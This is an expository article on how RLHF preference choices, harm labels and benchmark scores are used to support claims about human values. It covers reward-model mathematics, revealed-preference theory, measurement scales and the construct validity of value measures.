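# How preferences, labels and benchmark scores are justified as measures of human values

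## Responses, scores and claims about values

Companies that build AI assistants pay annotators to choose between the assistants' answers or give them labels such as "harmful". Researchers also write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, to compare systems on ethics or safety. People use these preferences, labels and scores to make value claims, which are statements about what people value, what is good for them, what ought to be done, or how far a system conforms to any of these. Whether the data can justify such claims is a question about both measurement and ethics, and researchers disagree about how to answer it.

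Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Answer A says that this sounds stressful, suggests one quick run-through and tells the user to rest. Answer B says that the user will be fine and should stop overthinking. Both answers are shortened from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where they illustrate a difference in style. An annotator picks A. A program learns from many thousands of such picks to predict which answers annotators favour, and a company trains its assistant to write answers that the program scores highly. The company then says that the assistant is "aligned with human values". This company is imaginary, but OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) uses the phrase to describe an aim for future systems, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues,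 2026) reports that firms market "value-aligned" products to governments.

### How choices train a system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses annotators' choices to shape an assistant's behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer. In the last step, the language model generated answers and the reward model scored them in place of the contractors. A learning algorithm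 adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its behaviour at the start of this step. Contractors preferred answers from the largest version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

By 2026, many developers were also using language models to choose between answers for much of their preference data. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model comparison less than a cent, and he describes AI feedback as a default method in the research literature. Developers still use human comparisons too, but the mix is not public for the latest models. In Constitutional AI, the version Anthropic introduced, a model compares two answers against a written principle, so people's judgments enter through the principle rather than through each choice. Using such data to support a claim about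 people therefore also requires showing that the model chooses as people would.

### The steps from a choice to a claim

Between the annotator's click and the company's sentence lie several inferences, and each can fail while the others hold.

A response is what a person gives when asked, such as a click. A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, which a response may or may not express. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to work out what the writer of the request wanted, not which answer they would like for themselves. They also changed the instructions between stages, putting helpfulness first when the contractors produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. A contractor could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages without a change of mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine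 Preferences* (2026) argues that responses often express no genuine preference, which would make it premature to ask how best to combine them.

Next, the preferences become a score. The reward model assumes that the chance of an annotator picking A over B depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked over the other. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded picks as well as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves the chances unchanged, and the scale has no natural zero. The InstructGPT team set zero at the average score of the contractors' own written answers. A high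 score thus means that annotators would probably pick the answer over the alternatives, but the answer may still be bad because, as Lambert points out, every answer on offer may be wrong.

The score also combines many influences into one number. In a lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the influence of the screen layout. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) settled on the name "reward model" to reflect developers' use of the model as a target for optimisation and to avoid suggesting that it accurately represents human values.

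Inferring what people value from the score requires two generalisations. The first is from these annotators to people at large. Some evidence suggests that a reward model learns more than the quirks of the individuals who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But all of these contractors had passed the same screening test, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, so the result provides little evidence about anyone else.

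The claim also moves from which answer a person liked to what that person values. The annotator who picked the gentler reply may care about kindness, may have thought the practical advice was better, or may simply have liked the longer text. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) observes that current methods record that one answer is better but not why. The annotator's choice therefore doesn't show which of these reasons was behind it. Researchers often take this step without discussing it. Most of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed never define values and use preferences in their place. The InstructGPT team was more careful, writing that its procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its contractors and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

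The team also declined to infer what a system should do from what people value. It said that it was not claiming that its researchers, contractors or customers were the right source of preferences.

### Labels and benchmark scores

A label such as "harmful" starts a similar chain of inference, but one step differs. The annotator reads one answer and decides whether a word chosen by someone else applies to it. Annotators can therefore judge every answer in a batch harmful, or none, which a comparison doesn't allow. Using the label as evidence of values requires showing that the annotators understood the word as the researchers did and could tell from the text whether it applied.

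Harmfulness is a construct, an abstract property that researchers can measure only through its signs. Ouyang and colleagues began by asking contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how somebody would use the output. A toxic paragraph does damage in a chatbot, for example, but may be what a developer needs to train a filter against toxic text. The team switched to narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Contractors can answer these from the page alone, but each is a proxy, something measured in place of the construct, and the two don't always match. A question about violent content picks out a harmless account of a battle but not a wrong dose of medicine that may harm somebody.

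With a benchmark, people make their judgments earlier, when they write the items and decide which answers count as right. At test time the AI system supplies the responses, and the score is a simple calculation, often the share of items answered correctly. The doubtful step is inferring that the score measures what the benchmark is named for. The InstructGPT team wanted to measure honesty, which would have meant comparing what the model states with what it believes. Because the team couldn't determine a model's beliefs, it used truthfulness as a proxy. It measured truthfulness partly with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and conceded that its measurements captured only a small part of what truthfulness means.

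Another of the team's tests used pairs of sentences designed to bring out social bias, and treated a model as unbiased if it assigned equal probability to both sentences in a pair. InstructGPT scored as more biased when the researchers told it to be respectful. They thought the instruction had made the model more confident in its choices in general, whether or not those choices followed a stereotype. If they were right, the change in score reflected the model's confidence rather than an increase in social bias.

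### Four kinds of value claim

"Value" has several meanings, which is part of the problem. In reinforcement learning it means an estimate of future reward, and Lambert complains that papers on RLHF use both this technical sense and the moral one without always distinguishing them. Even excluding the technical sense, there are four kinds of claim about values, and they need different evidence.

A claim about what people favour is a description. For example, the dataset directly supports the claim that the contractors, under the instructions they were given, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The same claim about people in general would also be a description, and a better sample could support it.

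An answer that people prefer may not be good for them. The gentle answer might leave the user calm but badly prepared, and annotators can't check this because they don't see how the presentation goes. Ouyang and colleagues give a commercial example in which a customer who builds a product on the model may want to maximise the time users spend on it, which may not benefit the users.

A record of choices cannot by itself establish what ought to be done. Suppose ten annotators compare two answers about a minority group. Eight pick A, and the other two, who belong to the group, pick B. With one vote each, A wins by eight to two. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that in such cases one may want to give more weight to the people most affected. If each of the two counts five times, B wins by ten to eight. The picks support the claim that most of these annotators favour A, but they do not establish which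 count to use, and a larger sample or perfectly sincere annotators would not change that. Lambert mentions in this connection David Hume's point that one cannot extract an "ought" from an "is". Choosing a count requires a principle, such as "an assistant should do what most of its users favour", which may well be a good one but has to be defended on grounds other than the dataset.

The fourth kind of claim, that a system conforms to some value, needs a standard as well as observations of the system. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, read the public documentation of six families of language models from five companies. All the developers named helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness as their objectives, but they often left unclear who had chosen these and rarely said which should take priority when they conflict. He argues that "value" is frequently a weasel word that passes off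 narrow service objectives as universal human values. A company can truthfully report that its assistant conforms to such a list while its customers believe it has promised much more. Which observations count as evidence also depends on the standard. A writer for OpenAI describes value alignment as a model's ability to hold high-level principles and act reasonably on them even in unfamiliar or adversarial situations, and good behaviour on familiar test items is only weak evidence of that ability.

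### Reliability and validity

Two terms from measurement theory recur throughout the dispute. Reliability is how far repeated measurement under the same conditions gives the same result, and validity is how far evidence and theory support the interpretation placed on a measurement. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is perfectly reliable, but anyone who takes its reading as their weight will be wrong. They can still use it to find out whether they have lost weight since Monday, because both readings contain the same error. Validity is therefore a property of how a measurement is interpreted for a particular purpose, not of the scale itself. Reliability still matters because a scale that gave a different figure each time would be useless for both purposes.

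Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure measures reliability only as agreement between people, since nobody was asked the same question twice. It does not show what the contractors were agreeing about. If they shared a weakness for long answers, which Lambert lists as a known bias in preference data, they would agree more often because of it, and hiring a thousand more people with the same weakness would make the result steadier but no more accurate. Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI feedback rests on the same distinction between consistency and accuracy. It says that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has the reverse. Several studies have found, for example, that models favour their own writing over other models', which is a consistent error. The rule is rough, though, since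 other work he cites finds that model judges are inconsistent too.

Researchers hold four main views on what could justify basing claims about values on responses. Some treat choices as measures of value. Others want value measures validated the way psychologists validate tests. A third group thinks that what can be inferred from annotators' labels depends on the role in which they answer, and a fourth denies that preferences are values at all. They differ on whether annotators' answers express stable preferences, what disagreement between annotators means, whether momentary approval matches what people value on reflection, and whether value benchmarks measure what their names imply.

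## The view that choices measure value

Economists have used choices as evidence of what people value for most of a century. Other people can observe a person's choices but can't directly observe their feelings. Choices are also easier to compare between people than ratings, because one person's "four out of five" may be another's "three". They are often more costly to fake than claims, since a shopper can say they care about hens without paying extra for free-range eggs. And if a person's choices obey certain rules, economists can prove that a numerical scale represents those choices.

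The argument that choices show value because the chooser gives something up applies only partly to AI. A user who pays for one assistant rather than another gives up money, but an annotator gives up nothing by picking an answer that will affect someone else. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the chooser giving anything up, and it is the stronger part of the case.

### Numbers that represent an order

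We can see which of two rods is longer by laying them side by side, and we can join them end to end to make a rod longer than either. Lengths in centimetres match these facts, since the longer rod has the larger number and the joined rods have the sum of the two. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, treat measurement as finding such a match between observed relations and relations among numbers. They had developed this theory with David Krantz and Amos Tversky in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). *From Utility Measurement to the Representational Theory of Measurement* traces the theory to Suppes's research on utility between 1953 and 1957, so preference was one of its subjects from the start.

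Anyone who proposes a scale has to prove that a match exists, a result called a representation theorem. They then have to work out which other sets of numbers would match just as well, because the scale can't support any statement that is true for one set and false for another.

For a finite number of answers, the theorem is that numbers can represent a person's preferences exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two answers, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Each answer's number can then be the count of answers that it is at least as good as, including itself. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the three answers get the numbers 3, 2 and 1. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has preferences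 that no numbers can represent, because A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's.

The scores 100, 2 and 1 represent the first person's order as well as 3, 2 and 1 do, so it makes no sense to ask whether A leads B by more than B leads C. *Measurement in Science*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the standard classification of scales, which groups them by how their numbers can change without losing information.

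| Scale | Changes that lose no information | Example | A statement it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | A person's ranking of answers | A ranks above B |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | It warmed twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length | This rod is twice as long as that one |

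A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies this classification of scales to AI. For example, a model's place on a leaderboard is ordinal, while the energy used to train it is on a ratio scale.

Some physicists doubted that psychology could do more than rank sensations. Norman Campbell argued that sensations can't be laid end to end like rods, so their sums and ratios have no meaning. In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey found a way round this by using trade-offs. If a person would accept an increase from 200 to at most 300 words to raise an answer's accuracy from poor to fair, and the same increase at most to raise it from fair to good, the two steps in accuracy are equal for that person. Enough trade-offs of this kind establish equal units for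 both length and accuracy, if they are consistent with one another. The method needs answers that vary in a controlled way, but the pairs in an ordinary preference dataset differ in many respects at once.

### Revealed preference

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to build the theory of demand on purchases alone, without assumptions about the buyer's satisfaction. In his approach, someone who takes A when B is available reveals a preference for A. His main condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that this person never takes B when A is available.

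When applied only to pairs, the axiom requires only that a person make the same choice each time they face the same pair. They can still choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that the axiom rules out this cycle if the person also chooses from sets of three. If they choose A from all three, they reject C, but they choose C when the only options are A and C, which violates the axiom. Choosing B or C from the three leads to the same kind of conflict. A person who obeys the axiom over all sets of two and three options therefore has a complete and transitive ranking, which yields an ordinal scale.

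Preference data for AI often can't test these conditions, because developers collect it in ways that guarantee the data meets them. For example, when an InstructGPT contractor ranked nine answers, the ranking yielded 36 pairwise comparisons, which were all transitive because they came from a single ordered list. Similarly, a form that offers only A or B makes every annotator's preferences look complete, because even an annotator who finds a kind evasion and a harsh truth impossible to compare has to choose one.

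### Choices between gambles

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used choices between gambles to obtain more than a ranking of options. The usual modern form of their theorem has four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are the conditions above, extended to gambles.

If someone prefers a good answer to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one, the continuity axiom requires that they find some gamble between the good and bad answers exactly as attractive as the middling one. A person who would accept no risk, however small, of an answer that gets somebody killed violates this axiom. The axiom therefore excludes absolute prohibitions, which many people would count among their values.

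The independence axiom says that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options should not change which one a person prefers. For example, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. In 1953, Maurice Allais described choices in which many people violate this axiom.

If a person obeys all four axioms, we can score outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. Suppose Priya is indifferent between a correct but clumsy answer and a gamble with a 90% chance of a correct, clear answer and a 10% chance of a wrong one. If the wrong answer scores 0 and the clear one 1, the clumsy one must score 0.9. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, so 20 for wrong, 29 for clumsy and 30 for clear would work equally well. On both scales the step from wrong to clumsy is nine times the step from clumsy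 to clear, which makes this an interval scale. But that ratio may partly reflect Priya's attitude to risk, since a more cautious person who saw the same differences between the answers might insist on better odds.

Lambert and colleagues observe that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in principle lets designers represent preferences by a numerical function, but that RLHF fits its assumptions poorly. For example, people's preferences change over time and may not be transitive. Annotators compare answers, not gambles, so their choices can't establish a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale.

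Training treats the scores as quantities that can be averaged. In the version described in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, it would favour a model whose answers score 3 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 1, over a model that always scores 0.9, even though no annotator has said that this gamble is worth taking.

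### The Bradley-Terry model

Reward models get their scale from how often people pick one answer over another. The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the basic idea in 1927. He supposed that an item's appeal to a person varies from moment to moment around a stable level, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that the person picks whichever item appeals more at the time. The person nearly always picks the item with the higher level when the two levels are far apart, but often picks the other when they are close. How often the person picks the lower item therefore indicates the distance between the levels.

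The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a closely related model in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the chance of picking A over B is A's share of the two strengths:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Luce showed in 1959 that this formula follows from an assumption about choice alone, namely that the odds of picking A rather than B don't depend on what else is on offer. Lambert derives the version used in RLHF by writing each strength as p = e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, positive or negative. This gives

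P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

and dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) turns this into the reward model's formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that Thurstone's account leads to the same formula if the momentary variation follows the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided curve, instead of the normal distribution. When Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the model to RLHF in 2017, they justified it as a case of Luce's rule, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024).

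One advantage of a single scale is that it makes testable predictions. Suppose annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Each preference has odds of 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply, so annotators should pick A over C with odds of about 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time. On the model's score scale, each 73% preference is a gap of about one point, and the two gaps add up to two points. Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve, predicts 89%, so the choice of curve makes little difference for these figures.

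Suppose the annotators pick A over C only 73% of the time, over enough trials that chance is an unlikely explanation. No scores fit, because A would have to be one point above B, B one point above C, and A only one point above C. This result rules out the single scale but not the order. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C, but mistakenly picks the lower-ranked answer 27% of the time however far apart the two answers are, would produce the same figures. Their choices would show which answers they prefer but not by how much.

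Developers can rarely run this check on individual pairs, because it requires many judgments of each pair. The InstructGPT team had a single contractor label most comparisons, to save money. When one person has judged a pair once, the recorded choice sets no limit on the gap in scores, because a larger gap always makes that choice more probable. The gaps in a trained reward model stay finite because the model has to fit many similar pairs and because developers stop training early. Lambert reports that they usually go through the data only once. A score therefore depends on how the neural network generalises as well as on people's choices.

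A weaker test, called strong stochastic transitivity, requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Any model with fixed scores and the same independent noise for every option must pass it. The case with three results of 73% passes, although it doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied the test to choices made by language models, and nearly every combination of model and dataset failed. In dilemmas about whom to sacrifice, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Developers who use AI feedback therefore can't assume that it reflects a single scale.

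That experiment provides no evidence about people, but Tversky reported in 1969 that some people choose in cycles between gambles. Pooling the choices of people who differ can also produce a cycle, even when each person is consistent, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows with three imaginary annotators. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes methods that estimate the chance of each choice directly, without assuming transitivity. These methods can fit cyclical choices, but they no longer give each answer a single number meant to measure its value.

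### What the scores cannot mean

Even if a single scale fits the choices perfectly, it doesn't show how many times as much people value one answer as another. The scale has no natural zero, so an answer that scores 2 is not twice as good as one that scores 1. Adding ten points to every score would fit the choices equally well, but the ratio would become 12 to 11. Ratios between the strengths p do stay constant, because the model fixes the strengths up to a multiplying constant, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) explains. But a strength 2.7 times as large means only that people pick that answer 2.7 times for every time they pick the other, not that they value it 2.7 times as much.

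Each request also has its own free constant. Annotators normally compare two answers to the same request, so their choices don't connect the scores of medical answers with the scores of poems. A developer could add five points to the score of every medical answer and leave the poems' scores unchanged, and the model would predict the same choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this. A company therefore can't infer from average scores of 3 for medicine and 1 for poetry that its assistant serves people better in medicine. It can compare two versions of the assistant on the same requests, because the constants then cancel.

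The constants cancel in training as well. In the ideal solution of the training problem, the assistant's chance of giving an answer is proportional to

(starting model's chance of giving it) × e^(r/τ),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding a constant to every answer's score multiplies all these quantities by the same factor, which disappears when the chances are scaled to sum to one. A reward model can thus do its job in training while its scores mean nothing across requests.

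*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens using one scale for all requests to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Comparing answers to different requests could link the scales, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that such comparisons are worth collecting because the answers tend to differ more in quality, which makes annotators' judgments more accurate. But an annotator would have to decide, for example, whether a poem suits one request better than a diagnosis suits another, and it isn't obvious that people have preferences about such things.

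A further difficulty concerns the unit. In Thurstone's account, the gap between two scores corresponds to

(difference in value to the person) / (amount of noise in their choices).

Choices alone can't separate how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, because the scores depend only on the ratio of strength of feeling to inconsistency. If one person cares twice as much about an issue as another but chooses twice as erratically, both will make the same choices and so get the same scores.

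Suppose, for example, that annotators pick a correctly spelled answer over a misspelt one 95% of the time, and that they split 60 to 40 between two kinds of advice about caring for a dying parent. The gap in scores is about 2.9 points for spelling and 0.4 for the advice. This doesn't show that spelling matters seven times as much as the care of the dying, because the advice may matter a great deal to everyone and be harder to judge. If the two effects add up, the reward model will still score a well-spelled answer with the less popular advice about 2.5 points higher than a misspelt answer with the more popular advice. Annotators might make the same choice, but the developer would have to collect that comparison to find out.

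Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer would provide separate evidence. Some developers ask, but Lambert writes that they usually keep only which answer was preferred. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its reward model was trained to score two answers further apart, by a wider margin, when annotators reported a stronger preference. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after finding that it brought diminishing improvements. That finding concerned performance and leaves open whether the ratings contained information about what people care about. Using the ratings would also bring back the problem of comparing one person's "much better" with another's, which was one reason for relying on choices.

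### Choices depend on beliefs as well as desires

An annotator comparing two answers about a child's dose of paracetamol might pick the one with the wrong dose because they think it is right. The choice would be a poor guide to what the annotator values, since they want the child to get the right dose. Another annotator might know the dose is wrong and pick the same answer because it is more polite, and the data would not distinguish the two choices.

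Daniel Hausman objects to revealed preference in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, which he defines as a person's overall rankings of alternatives. He argues that a choice reveals a preference only if one knows what the person believed. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that people's choices can also differ from their preferences, for instance when they follow a social rule instead of their own ranking. In his later example, a guest leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but would take one if there were two. These choices make sense, but they violate the weak axiom of revealed preference because the guest chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second.

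Annotators' choices may also depend on how well they expect the system they are training to perform. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer that it learn the short road, and someone who expects mistakes should prefer the long one, even if both care equally about time and safety. The usual models of preference in RLHF leave out this difference because they assume that people judge either what happened in the clip they were shown or how good each action would be if the car drove perfectly afterwards.

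To test whether such beliefs affect choices, the team randomly assigned 259 people recruited online to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that could end badly if the car executed it imperfectly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving. The team removed people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, which left 46 in each. It analysed only the answers that participants reported being extremely confident in, and averaged these for each person.

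Participants who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these groups, the person who had seen the crashes was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

This is modest evidence that beliefs affect choices. The team discarded the data of more than 40% of the participants, and it told everyone that their choices would help improve a self-driving car, wording chosen to make them think about how the car might behave later. Annotators who compare two paragraphs of text may think much less about what the system will do with their choice. Watching a car crash may also have affected people's choices by making them care more about safety, as well as by making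 them trust the car less. Written comments collected after the videos suggest that people did think worse of the car, but the comments don't show that concern for safety stayed the same. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of beliefs from the effect of values, which is a version of the problem it was meant to study.

Dandekar and colleagues also used simulations to examine how mistaken beliefs affect training. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff, and a fixed share of its moves were random. When half its moves were random, training on choices that assumed perfect control gave an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for choices that assumed its real level of control. When only a tenth were random, choices that assumed perfect control worked better. Still, a choice that helps train one system can hinder the training of another, even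 though the annotator's values are the same.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer offer an uncompromising defence of revealed preference in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economic models make no claims about what goes on in people's heads. On their view, saying that someone prefers A describes what they choose, and a utility function summarises those choices. Evidence about beliefs or feelings therefore can't refute a model, which should be judged by how well it accounts for choices. This view works well for the claim that annotators given certain instructions will usually pick one answer over another. It doesn't support a company's claim that its assistant is aligned with human values, because that claim is about more than which answers people pick. Gul and Pesendorfer also define welfare in terms of choice, so their account leaves open whether people are better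 off when they get what they choose.

One could also try to infer beliefs and desires together. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that someone whose choices obey a demanding set of axioms acts as if they had definite probabilities for events and utilities for outcomes, and that their choices determine both. The proof requires choices among a vast range of options whose outcomes depend on uncertain events, and it assumes that an outcome is worth the same whichever event occurs. Preference datasets don't contain anything close to that range of choices. To draw a conclusion about a person's values from their choice between two answers about paracetamol, we would also need evidence of what they believed about the dose.

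Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) accepts this point but argues that it is a less serious problem than critics suppose. Someone who infers preferences from choices has to describe the options as the chooser saw them, which requires some assumptions about the chooser's beliefs. But the preferences themselves can still be patterns in choice. Under such a description, the first annotator in the example chose "the answer that I think has the right dose", which reveals a preference for correct doses. The polite guest declined "the last apple", which is a different option from "one of two apples", so the guest no longer breaks the weak axiom.

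This reply preserves the inference from choices to preferences but requires more evidence for it. A researcher with enough freedom to redescribe the options could make any set of choices look consistent, even a cycle, and the axioms would then exclude nothing. Any redescription therefore has to be based on evidence about how people understood the options, such as annotators' reports of what they thought an answer claimed and whether they had checked it. Most preference datasets lack this evidence because they record only the two texts and the choice.

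## The view that value measures must be validated like psychological tests

Psychologists often study attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. People may answer an anxiety questionnaire consistently while their answers reflect something else, such as a wish to seem sensitive. Psychologists are therefore supposed to collect evidence about what the scores measure before treating the questionnaire as a measure of anxiety. A second group of researchers thinks that harmlessness and fairness are also unobservable, and that anyone who claims to measure them should provide the same kind of evidence.

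A case from American healthcare shows what can go wrong without such validation. Hospitals and insurers have used statistical models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health problems. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but many of the models predicted the cost of each patient's care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, fewer than one would expect given the poorer average health of Black Americans. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients.

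*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses this case to argue that many harms from computer systems come from measuring the wrong thing. Computer scientists usually test a model by how well it predicts new cases, but a model that predicted costs perfectly would still have passed over these patients. Similarly, a reward model could perfectly predict which answers annotators call harmless even if their labels were a poor guide to which answers do harm.

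### Building up evidence about a test

Psychologists used to validate a test mainly by comparing it with a criterion, another measure they already trusted. They might compare a multiple-choice spelling test with dictation and report the correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when there is no such relation.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked what to do when no criterion is good enough to trust. They imagined checking a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings, which are no better a standard than the test. The psychiatrist finds one patient easy-going but rates him rigid anyway, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter.

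Their alternative was to collect many imperfect pieces of evidence. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, its scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than other patients. The scores have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. Each result is weak evidence alone, but together they fit anxiety much better than ambition.

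These expectations come from a theory of how anxiety relates to other things, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, or network of laws. The network has to make predictions that could turn out false, and if a test keeps failing them, its users can't go on claiming that it measures the construct. A single failure is harder to interpret, because the fault could lie in the test, the measure it was compared with, or the theory.

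This procedure can look circular, since the evidence for each measure comes from other fallible measures. Cronbach and Meehl answered with the history of the thermometer. People first had reason to trust it because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. It then proved more consistent than touch, giving nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Eventually the kinetic theory, which describes heat as the motion of molecules, explained why mercury expands when heated. By then touch, the original standard, had become minor and rather unreliable evidence.

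A measure of harmlessness could likewise start from annotators' impressions and later correct them. This is plausible for physical injury, because medicine has theories of what injures people. It is less plausible for whether an insult counts as harm, because no discovery about insults would settle that question the way the kinetic theory settled what a thermometer measures.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added two requirements. Agreement should be shown between measures that use independent methods, because two halves of the same questionnaire may agree only because they share a format. A measure also should not agree too closely with measures of something else. Their classic example was a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike had examined in 1936. Three of its parts had correlations of only 0.23 to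 0.31 with each other and, on average, correlated more closely with parts of a general mental ability test, so there was little reason to think that the test measured a separate social ability.

In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick brought all these kinds of evidence together under construct validity, which he treated as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, lists his six aspects of construct validity, including whether a score generalises to other populations and settings and what risks its use creates. Including these risks was his most disputed addition. Jacobs and Wallach defend it, arguing that measurements can change the thing measured. When American school districts judged teachers by the change in their pupils' test scores, some teachers taught to the test, and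 the districts' measure came to shape what effective teaching meant.

### Four levels between an idea and a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, brought this tradition to the evaluation of AI. They adapted a scheme with four levels from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier:

- The background concept is the whole range of things that people mean by a word.
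- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which says what observable signs to look for and how to combine them.
- The instrument is whatever produces the measurements, such as annotators with written guidelines.
- The measurements are the results.

Suppose a company wants to know how harmless its assistant's answers to health questions are. At the level of the background concept, "harmless" can mean that an answer injures nobody, that it offends nobody, or that it misleads nobody. People disagree about whether refusing to answer is harmless when the user needed the information.

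The company's systematized concept is that an answer is harmful if following it would carry a greater risk of physical injury than following current medical guidance. The company lists three signs of a harmful answer: a dangerous dose, a dangerous combination of medicines, and advice to wait when the symptoms suggest an emergency. An answer counts as harmful if it has at least one of these signs and harmless otherwise.

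The instrument is a panel of three nurses. They read each answer separately and tick any of the three dangers they find, using guidelines with examples and counterexamples. A program labels the answer "harmful" if at least two nurses tick the same danger, and "harmless" otherwise.

The nurses then review 2,000 answers and label 1,940 of them, or 97%, "harmless". Whether the 97% applies to the company's users depends on where the questions came from. If staff made them up in an afternoon, the figure for real users could be very different, because users describe their symptoms vaguely and forget to mention other medicines.

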